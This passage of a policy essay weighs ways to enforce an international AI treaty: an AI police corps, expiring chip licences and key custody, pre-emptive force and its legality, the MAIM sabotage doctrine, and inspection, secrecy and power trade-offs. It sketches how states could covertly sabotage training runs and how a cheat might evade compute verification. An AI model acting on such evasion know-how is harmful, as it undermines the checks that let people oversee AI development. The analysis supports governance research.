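A corps that recruited its own officers would avoid the problem seen in Rwanda, because no government could withhold them. The UN already has a small corps of this kind, the Standing Police Capacity, whose few dozen officers help set up new missions but do not raid buildings.

An AI corps would need a commander, presumably under the authority's director, and a legal basis for arrests. The UN's police in Kosovo could arrest people because a Security Council resolution had put the whole territory under UN administration. If an officer of the corps detained an engineer in Nevada without such a resolution or an American law, local police would treat the detention as kidnapping.

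The size of the force matters less than the host state's attitude. A few hundred officers could hold a data centre if the local police helped or stood aside, much as 3,300 neutral soldiers were enough in the Saar once Germany had accepted them. If the host state sent its army to keep the officers out, no force that an international body could plausibly afford would be enough.

A corps would therefore be most useful to a government that has agreed to a halt but can't rely on its own people, perhaps because the developer has bribed the local police chief. It could also guard switched-off chips so that the host could not secretly restart them after the inspectors left. Guards recruited from several countries with no AI industry would be easier to accept than American or Chinese ones. A corps of 500 officers, for example, would cost $100 million a year at $200,000 each, which rich countries that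 take the danger seriously could afford.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Each licensed chip would contain a small secure processor with its own serial number and a public key, a long number that can be used to check a digital signature but not to create one. The authority would keep the matching private key and use it to sign licences, each naming a chip and an expiry date. The secure processor would check the licence when the chip starts and at intervals afterwards. Without a valid licence, the chip would not run, or would run very slowly. The chip would not need an internet connection, because a technician could bring the new licence on a memory stick.

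The length of the licence determines how much a violator can do before it expires. Since 10,000 H100s reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, an owner with a 30-day licence could complete ten illegal runs before the chips stopped. With a one-day licence, the owner would get through

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about a third of one run. For 100,000 chips even a day is too long. Very short licences have a cost, though, because a fault at the licensing office could then shut down hospitals and banks that use AI quite legally.

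The authority could limit what chips do instead of switching them off. *Article VII* of the website draft would let it restrict the speed of the chips, the precision of their calculations or the connections between them. Scher considers connections a promising target because, in a common form of large-scale training, groups of perhaps 64 chips each process some of the data and then exchange their results at every step. Groups that answer customers' questions hardly need to communicate, so a slow connection between groups would cripple training but barely affect ordinary use, at least until developers learn to train with less communication.

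### Who would hold the keys?

Cryptographers can split a signing key so that several holders have to cooperate to sign a licence. If any three of five holders can sign, no single government can stop the world's chips, but three can by refusing to sign. If the United States and China each held half of a key and both had to sign, either could shut down every licensed chip in the world by not signing. If one signature were enough, each could keep its own developers' chips running even if the other objected.

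The veto problem arises here too, except that a government can't get around the loss of its licences by telling its police to keep inspectors out, as it could after losing a vote. Its engineers would have to defeat the lock, which might take them months, and they might fail.

Few governments will want to buy chips that a rival can turn off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that they could, and has used the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A master key would also be a valuable target for thieves, who could use it to unlock chips or threaten to shut them down.

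### What existed by December 2026

Chip tracking was close to becoming law in the United States, but licensing was not. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify where their advanced chips are. They could use inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip itself, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which both houses still had to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

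The Act would not let anyone disable a smuggled chip. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors it, told Reuters in 2025 that regulators should also write rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting. Infobae reports that he will try again in 2027 with a bill requiring each advanced chip to verify its operating licence.

It is somewhat unclear whether the current Act would permit this. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document supporting the law, claims that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause the group cites only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring them, so a manufacturer could apparently still install one.

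Nvidia has gone further on tracking than its earlier public statements suggested. Its representatives told Foster privately that they could meet the Act's requirements, though he says they put nothing in writing. At the end of November, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* puts its coverage at more than 100,000 processors, which is a useful start, but Nvidia has sold millions.

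Existing export licences are paper documents, so chips keep working if their owner breaks the conditions after delivery. Under the American rule of November 2026, exporters need these licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

### Chips already sold

Licensing would come too late for the chips that already exist. Their owners could decline to install new software, as Scher and colleagues point out, and an authority cannot make them install it unless it knows where the chips are. A harder problem, Scher adds, is that the lock has to withstand a state that owns the chip, can open it in a laboratory and has years to experiment.

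Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that locks secure enough to hold against a state worried about getting caught would take two to five years to develop. They had seen little progress by late 2025. Weaker versions could be ready in months. They hope engineers could refit existing chips within one or two years, but only if someone is already tracking them.

Old, unlocked chips would remain a problem even though new, locked ones would soon outnumber them. If a country has a million locked chips and 10,000 unlocked ones, 99% of its computing power is under control, but it can still reach the limit in three days with the other 1%. An American lock would also not apply to chips designed and made in China.

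*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three problems: stopping people from acquiring uncontrolled computing power, finding whatever is already outside the system, and keeping what is inside from escaping. A lock mainly solves the third. The paper also defines an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of computation below which a given policy stops working. Chip licensing reaches that point when a dangerous run can be done on gaming hardware, which nobody proposes to license.

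Licensing is the most promising of the four methods for new data centres in the 2030s, but it would do very little about an illegal training run next year.

### The protective-action article

Both versions of MIRI's treaty provide for the use of force. Article XII of the website draft covers "protective actions", and Scher and colleagues kept it almost word for word in their November 2025 version. MIRI's May 2026 summary still includes it.

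The article starts from Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence, and adds that self-defence against superintelligence "may require pre-emptive actions". A member with credible evidence that another member or a non-member is building superintelligence, or is about to start, could sabotage the project with a cyber attack, seize the chips or bomb them. It would first have to try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency, which would presumably include a month-long training run.

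The attacker would have to keep the action proportionate, publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and stop once somebody had verified that the threat was over. It could not annex territory or use the threat as an excuse to overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a "measured" action.

The wording hardly changed between the two versions, but its effect did, because different bodies now apply it. In the website draft, an independent agency can certify that the dangerous activity has ended, and a majority of 15 states can find that an attack was unnecessary. In the later version, the coalition certifies and the Executive Council reviews, and the United States and China can each veto both decisions. The United States could therefore bomb a data centre in Brazil and then veto a finding that the attack was unnecessary.

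Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that states would attack anyway if they felt threatened enough, and that clear terms strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. The first claim is probably true. Abecassis, a co-author, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition. MIRI argues elsewhere that the coalition could restrain countries that never join, because it would control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. Bombing would then be a last resort against a state that had obtained chips despite these controls.

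### Would it be legal?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits force between states, but the Security Council can authorise it under Chapter VII, and Article 51 permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state can also invite foreign troops onto its territory.

Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may defend itself before it is attacked if an attack is imminent. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Attacking an enemy who is about to strike is called pre-emptive, while attacking one who may become dangerous later is called preventive, and most states consider preventive attacks illegal.

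In 2004 a UN panel on global threats objected to preventive force on the grounds that "allowing one to so act is to allow all." It recommended that a state with good evidence of a more distant threat take its case to the Security Council.

MIRI's article uses the word "pre-emptive" for something closer to prevention. It requires work on superintelligence to be imminent, whereas the *Caroline* formula requires an imminent attack. A company that trains a model in its own country has attacked nobody and may not intend to. Because the treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits is working on superintelligence, high electricity use could be the evidence used to justify attacking them.

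Some lawyers would define imminence broadly enough to include the last moment when defence is still possible. This is MIRI's best argument. A country can deter a neighbour that already has a nuclear bomb, but if nobody can control a superintelligence once it exists, the last chance to act comes before training ends. But the attacker alone would judge when that moment had come, based on a prediction that even the software's developers can't make reliably.

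The treaty could not by itself settle whether force is lawful. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty, and states outside the agreement would not have consented to its terms. Members might consent in advance to attacks on their own territory, though lawyers dispute whether that consent remains valid once the government objects. The 1960 treaty that guaranteed Cyprus's independence gave Greece, Turkey and Britain a right to "take action" if the country's constitutional order broke down. Turkey invoked it in 1974 after a Greek-backed coup, and its troops are still in Cyprus. MIRI's ban on permanent occupation is sensible but may not be enough, since Turkey was also supposed to act only to restore the earlier order.

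The closest precedent for bombing a hazard that involves no enemy is Britain's bombing of the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* in March 1967. The ship, registered in Liberia, had run aground off Cornwall, and British aircraft bombed it to burn the remaining oil. Hardly anyone objected, but the ship was an abandoned wreck outside any country's territory, and no government wanted it to keep leaking.

### Osirak

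On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to start. Israel called this self-defence, arguing that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter but imposed no sanctions.

The attack succeeded in the narrow sense that Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. But Osirak was poorly suited to producing bomb material, and French technicians worked on site and IAEA inspectors visited. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded from Iraqi sources that the country had been drifting towards a weapons option before the attack and committed itself to a secret programme afterwards. That programme used uranium instead of plutonium, and the inspectors missed it for years. Defenders of the attack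 reply that Iraq would otherwise have had both routes to a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can rule that out, but ending the secret programme took a war and inspectors with extraordinary powers.

Force has worked more cleanly at least once. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Syria cleared the site, let inspectors visit it once, and does not seem to have tried to build another. It had built the plant in secret with North Korean help and had no other like it.

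### Iran since June 2025

In June 2025, the United States joined Israel's attack on Iran and bombed several sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. The legal reaction was much milder than after Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The leaders of the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and the Security Council did not condemn the strikes. This suggests that powerful states will tolerate preventive force against a government they distrust, but such tolerance does not amount to a change in the law.

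The strikes badly damaged plants that Iran had spent two decades building. Inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since, so nobody outside Iran can say how long the strikes set it back. The strikes also did not end the conflict. A new war began in February 2026, and in December Trump still wanted Congress to fund it, according to a Brookings researcher quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

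A data centre would be an easier target in one respect, because a state under a chip embargo could not readily replace the chips. At the price that Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. But a copy of the half-trained model would survive on a hard drive elsewhere. The government could also build its next cluster underground, as Iran did with its enrichment plant at Fordow. The chips in a cluster of 10,000 draw about 7 megawatts, which is manageable in a tunnel with a good cooling system.

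Inspection and force also undermine each other. Members of MIRI's coalition would update the register of their declared sites every 90 days, and Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips at such sites because they are easier to disable there. A government that expects to fall out with Washington or Beijing will see the register as a list of targets and has good reason to leave sites off it.

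### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a kind of enforcement that needs no authority. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which deters states from trying. They think this already describes the position of the great powers fairly well.

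The sabotage would begin with spying and covert cyber attacks that spoil a training run, then move to open attacks on power supplies, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these steps clear to each other and to build data centres far from cities, both to keep a crisis from spreading. Scher and colleagues left a location rule out of their treaty, partly because many data centres are already near cities.

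Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would at least give China a way to respond to a secret training run in Nevada. Bombing the site would be irrational because the United States would retaliate with far greater force, but Chinese hackers might corrupt the training data or damage the cooling system.

Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work, because governments cannot see how far a rival's project has progressed and no obvious line separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) looks for changes that would make the idea meet the usual conditions for deterrence. A defender could answer that Cold War red lines were often vague too, and the vagueness made both sides cautious.

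Timing is a more serious weakness. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack with the missiles it has left, but a saboteur has to act before the rival finishes its project, perhaps within weeks, and may never get another chance. That encourages countries to attack early and on weak evidence, and it gives a country that fears sabotage strong reason to hide its project and hurry.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but three years later Iran had far more than before. Covert sabotage is also a poor warning, because large training runs break down so often that engineers might well blame a faulty chip, replace it and continue. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

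## What does stronger enforcement cost in membership, secrecy and concentrated power?

A state can bomb or sabotage a data centre without any other state's agreement. Inspections, halt orders and licensed chips are milder, but they need a treaty, and a state can refuse to join a body that might punish it. A state that joins has to give foreigners access that could expose its secrets, and it helps to create an institution that a rival may one day control.

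### How often do states agree to be punished?

In *What's Left Out and Why?* (2012), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos examined 234 agreements drawn at random from the UN's treaty collection. A third of them contained formal punishments, but the share was half as large among security agreements, which are the closest to an agreement limiting AI.

| Subject | Agreements | With formal punishments |
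|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 46% |
| Human rights | 41 | 44% |
| Security | 47 | 17% |
| Environment | 43 | 9% |

The count is generous, because it includes treaties that only let a member complain to the Security Council, such as the Biological Weapons Convention.

States seem to accept punishments when they see a need for them. Agreements were about 30 percentage points more likely to include punishments when members had a strong incentive to cheat, as they would under an AI treaty. But fourteen agreements lacked the punishments that the statistical model predicted, and their members tended to have very different political systems. On Freedom House's seven-point scale of political freedom, the least similar members of these agreements were 4.4 points apart on average, compared with 1.6 points in the other agreements. Koremenos suggests that leaving punishments out of the written agreement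 lets governments be lenient with friendly states.

That evidence is thin, since only nine of the fourteen had scores and two other measures of difference showed no clear gap. Still, few pairs of states differ more than the United States and China, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has a similar mix of members, also has no punishment clause.

Inspection is easier to accept than stronger forms of enforcement. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that an international organisation has a formal monitoring role in 63% of the sampled disarmament agreements, but in less than a quarter of other security agreements.

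States also prefer agreements they can leave. Koremenos (2016) reports in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* that about 70% of the agreements have a withdrawal clause, and only 13 have no withdrawal clause, no escape clause for hard times and no time limit. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more likely to sign an environmental treaty if it has a withdrawal clause with a fairly long notice period. MIRI's agreement has a long notice period of twelve months, but a departing state would also have to give up most of its chips. That makes leaving harder and would probably keep some states from joining.

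These figures don't show how many states stayed out because of a punishment clause, since the sample contains only concluded agreements. The International Criminal Court is a better guide. It can try a country's soldiers and head of state, and the United States, China, Russia and India are not members.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, doubt that a central AI body could have both wide membership and strict rules, and describe this as a choice between breadth and depth. They cite the 2015 Paris climate agreement, whose drafters left out most legal obligations so that an American president could join without Senate approval. The United States has since left the agreement twice, so even the weaker rules did not secure its membership for long.

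### What could persuade them to join?

One remedy is to reserve something valuable for members. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, stopped members from trading those chemicals with outsiders, and every UN member has joined it. The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts chemical trade with non-members, and American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to ratify it partly because they feared losing exports. The trade rules probably helped both treaties attract members, though cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals also made the Montreal Protocol easier to accept.

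AI chips could serve the same purpose, since MIRI's coalition would normally sell them only to members. The coalition could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet, according to Scher and colleagues. These terms would give Brazil a strong reason to join, but not the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. China's reason to join will weaken as its own chip industry grows.

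Countries outside the body could also receive benefits for obeying its main rule. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, trade in AI products and part of a 10% stake in the project, even if they never joined. Half of the stake would be split equally among them. If the project were worth $5 trillion and 190 countries qualified, each would get about $1.3 billion from that half. This is a lot for a small state, but it depends on the project succeeding.

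Governments could also join in stages, as in MIRI's sequence, which begins with warnings and promises. Cihon and colleagues note that the trade and ozone regimes both gained members and stricter rules over time. But the trade regime took nearly half a century to get from the first general agreement in 1947 to the World Trade Organization, and an AI treaty would not have that long.

A small founding group can move much faster than a large one. In 1947, 19 countries agreed within eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%. Forethought's project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would write the rules and invite other countries later.

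China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes that Washington would refuse to accept it as one. The danger is that China would build a rival project instead. In a 2025 count by Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters that it could identify, and China had about 15%, which is easily enough to break a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

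Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that any such design will work before a crisis. He argues that the United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty and wants little from other countries on AI, and that governments will keep changing their minds about which risks matter while diplomats negotiate. He expects narrow agreements, made hurriedly after something has gone wrong, and wants researchers to prepare separate measures that leaders could adopt one at a time. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to two months after the Hugging Face attack fits this prediction fairly well.

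### What would vetoes for Washington and Beijing buy?

Vetoes would mainly help get two states to sign. When smaller states objected to the Security Council veto in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft UN Charter to show them that there would be no Charter without the veto. No permanent member of the Council, all of which hold vetoes, has left the UN. Japan left the League of Nations after the League's Assembly voted 42 to 1 in February 1933 to condemn its occupation of Manchuria.

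Koremenos's general explanation for such arrangements is that if a body depends on the money or power of a few large states, those states will want extra rights before they take on most of the work. Vetoes would also reassure each of the two governments that the other could not assemble a majority against it.

In return, the authority would lose its power over the two countries that matter most, as the Nevada case showed. By Epoch's figures, about nine-tenths of the computing power in known large clusters would be in countries that could block enforcement against themselves. Other members would have to obey rules that the two strongest could waive for themselves, and some might see no reason to comply.

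The two governments could still restrain each other by threatening to resume their own large training runs. If that threat is enough, the vetoes weaken enforcement fairly little, but they could make it almost useless if a lead of a few months is decisive.

Forethought's weighted voting is a milder version. The United States would hold 52% of the equity that determines votes, so it could settle most questions alone. Releasing a model's weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block a release. The others could never outvote the United States, but they could restrain it on the largest decisions.

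### What does an inspector need to see?

Leicht expects secrecy to be a major obstacle, because the American and Chinese governments have begun to guard their leading models as strategic assets. They may want to hide even a model's parameter count. How much an inspector has to learn depends on what they are checking.

| Question | What the inspector needs | What the owner can keep hidden |
|---|---|---|
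| How many chips are here? | Access to the racks, serial numbers and delivery records | Everything running on the chips |
| Is a large training run under way? | Power readings and the volume of traffic between chips | Weights, training data and customers' questions |
| Did a declared run stay within its limit? | Logs, and a chance to repeat parts of the run | The weights, if the repeat takes place in a sealed room on site |
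| Did the developer use only permitted methods? | The training code | Very little |
| Is the finished model dangerous? | Time to test it under supervision | The weights, if the owner operates the model |

Repeating parts of a run is one of the methods on MIRI's list. Yonadav Shavit described a version of it in 2023. During training, the developer regularly records a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The inspector later picks some stretches of the run at random. The developer supplies the saved weights and data for those stretches, a trusted machine repeats the calculation, and the inspector compares the result with the next fingerprint. If 5% of the records are false, checking 60 stretches finds at least one false record with a probability of

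1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

The inspector only needs to learn whether the results match. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so the machine would have to accept small discrepancies, and a cheat might hide something in them. The method also doesn't cover undeclared chips.

Arms control inspections have protected secrets in similar ways. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. They could weigh large vehicles leaving the plant and X-ray some of them, but they could not go inside. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed devices that would measure a warhead's plutonium and show only a pass or fail light. They never put the devices into use, so the devices are weaker evidence than the factory inspections that verification can protect secrets.

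MIRI's agreement would require developers to disclose much more. For a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to show the coalition all its code and training data. Staff would inspect them under supervision, with a log of who saw what, and the American and Chinese inspectors could not carry away data or storage devices. But the coalition could demand copies of the model during training and afterwards. If one office held models from dozens of developers, it would be an attractive target for theft.

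Scher and colleagues concede that the lighter inspection they propose for military data centres might make the agreement look unfair. It would also mean that inspectors know least about the sites where a government is most likely to hide a forbidden training run.

### What would a leak do to the limit?

A state that stole the weights of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have a model that took a hundred times the training compute MIRI's limit allows. Compute monitoring would not detect this, because the state would not have to do a training run.

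A leaked training method does damage more slowly, but it undermines everyone's compliance at once, and the authority cannot recall it. If the method made training three times as efficient, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what previously took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. To keep the same protection, the authority would have to cut its limit to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and its limit for undeclared clusters from 16 chips to about five.

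In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The leak came from a joint project between friendly states, so it is as much a warning about Forethought's plan as about inspections.

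The best reply is that these secrets are already at risk, because developers hire each other's researchers and intelligence services try to steal them. An inspector who sees only racks and power readings adds very little to that risk. Under a strict limit, new models would also be small by today's standards. This argument is much weaker for the training code and for the older, larger models that owners would still be running in the same buildings.

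### Who would control the authority?

Control of a body that can halt AI development is tempting, because its leading members could let their own developers continue and stop everyone else's. Even fairly applied rules would favour whoever was ahead when they took effect. A company that already owned a model trained above MIRI's limit could keep selling it, while a newcomer could not legally train one to match it. Models with public weights would reduce this advantage.

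Companies might capture the authority too. Cihon and colleagues think a single regulator makes lobbying cheaper, and they cite undue corporate influence at the WHO during the 2009 flu pandemic. Few people would have the skills to be inspectors, and many of them would have worked for the developers they inspect or would hope to later.

Some governments would use the treaty against their own citizens. Interpol circulates notices asking national police forces to find and arrest wanted people. China obtained one against Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany, and police in South Korea and Italy detained him before Interpol deleted it in 2018. A government could similarly accuse a dissident programmer of forbidden AI research and ask other treaty members to help.

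Scher and colleagues reply that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so the monitoring could be narrow. The monitoring would have to broaden if ordinary computers became powerful enough to train dangerous models. They say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would certainly be morally undesirable.

They reply more broadly that doing nothing would concentrate power more. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with government help, and between one and ten people to control it. They argue that a halt would give societies time to set up better institutions, and they propose restricting the treaty's powers to narrow purposes, sharing control among several governments and making its operation transparent.

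This argument is strong if somebody can soon build superintelligence and control it. A few abusive inspections would then do little harm compared with the concentration of power they are meant to prevent. But Scher and colleagues think that present methods would produce a superintelligence nobody controls. In that case, its makers would gain no lasting power, and the reason for a treaty would be survival. If superintelligence is many decades away, the treaty's intrusions would begin long before the concentration of power they are meant to prevent.

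The comparison may show that an agreement is better than none, but it also cannot justify every power in the treaty. A file on every AI researcher gives a government new control over its people, while a power meter in a data centre gives it hardly any. Scher and colleagues note that the United States already watches people and restricts nuclear research. This shows that such powers are feasible, but it offers little reassurance about adding more.

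Forethought would rely on democracies to check one another. It argues that each would fear domination by the others and insist on safeguards, and that few democratic leaders want a dictatorship. All nine founders would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. Each would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it.

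Half of the data centres would be in the United States. The chips there would need a decrypted copy of the model to run it, so a government that seized the buildings might not need the other founders' permission to use it. The shutdown switches would help only if that government could not disconnect them first. Forethought itself lists concentrated power among its main worries about the plan.

### Would several bodies be safer than one?

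In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect several overlapping institutions, none with authority over the rest. Some would assess the science, and others would set standards, spread AI's benefits or deal with security threats. Each could have different members, so a country that refused to join one could still join another.

Dividing enforcement among several bodies would appeal to anyone worried about concentrated power, because a government that captured one body would control only part of the system. Cihon and colleagues also warn that the collapse of a single flagship institution could discredit later attempts, whereas several bodies would all have to fail at once to have the same effect.

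When international bodies overlap, states and companies can choose the one that suits them. Rich countries resisted a UN trade forum's attempts to deal with intellectual property, pushed the subject to a specialised agency and then moved it to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of poorer countries. The United States has led most of the successful moves of this kind, so overlap may favour the powerful more than it restrains them. Shipowners can similarly register a vessel in a country with lax rules. Klein and Patrick acknowledge this problem, along with gaps between institutions and duplicated work.

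International bodies can also work against each other by accident. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and its members did not agree to phase those down until 2016.

How much protection overlap gives depends on whether a developer needs permission from one body or from all of them. Suppose there are three, and each has an independent 10% chance of being under the control of the developer's friends. If one licence is enough, the chance that a friendly body will grant it is

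1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%.

If the developer needs approval from all three, the chance that friends control every decision falls to 0.1^3, or one in a thousand. But a rival who captured any one of them could block a harmless run.

A safer design would divide the work without letting anyone choose between regulators. One body could count chips, another could order halts, and a separate court could review the orders. Klein and Patrick's division by function is similar. However, if each body has its own membership, a state can join the ones that share benefits and stay out of the one that enforces limits.

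### The price of each power

In this table, E marks entries based on a case or data, and A marks entries based on argument. Most E entries come from other fields, so applying them to AI also takes some argument.

| Power | What it adds to enforcement | Cost in membership | Cost in secrecy | Cost in concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter and inspect declared sites | Early warning of an unexpected run (A) | Low, since most sampled disarmament agreements give an international body a monitoring role (E) | Low if inspectors see only racks and meters (A) | Low (A) |
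| Examine training code and models | A check on forbidden methods (A) | High for the United States and China (A) | High, since leaked centrifuge designs spread to several countries (E) | Whoever receives the reports learns rivals' methods (A) |
| Inspect suspected sites without a veto | A way into undeclared sites (A) | Low on paper, since 193 states accept it for chemical weapons, but apparently none has used it (E) | High, as the spying dispute in Iraq showed (E) | Rivals could harass each other (A) |
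| Halt a run by majority vote | Stops a model before it exists (A) | High, since the Soviet Union refused Baruch's plan to end the veto (E) | Moderate, because voters need to see logs (A) | A majority could hold back a competitor (A) |
| Withhold chips from outsiders | Slows a violator (A) | Probably a gain, as with trade limits in the ozone treaty (E), except among chip-making states (A) | Low (A) | Gives chip-making states a hold over the rest (A) |
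| Let one official issue emergency orders | Action within hours (E) | High (A) | Moderate, since an order may rest on secret evidence, as in Kosovo (E) | High, given the abuses in Bosnia and Kosovo (E) |
| License chips and let them expire | A halt without entering the building (A) | High, since China questioned Nvidia about remote shutdown (E) | Low (A) | High if a few governments hold the keys (A) |
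| Monitor researchers | Some chance of finding secret work on methods (A) | Moderate (A) | High, because interviews can reveal methods (A) | High, given the misuse of Interpol notices (E) |
| Permit members to use force | Destroys a site (E), but not copies elsewhere (A) | High, since Iran kept inspectors out of bombed sites (E) | High, because a register of sites can serve as a target list (A) | High, because only strong states could use it against others (A) |
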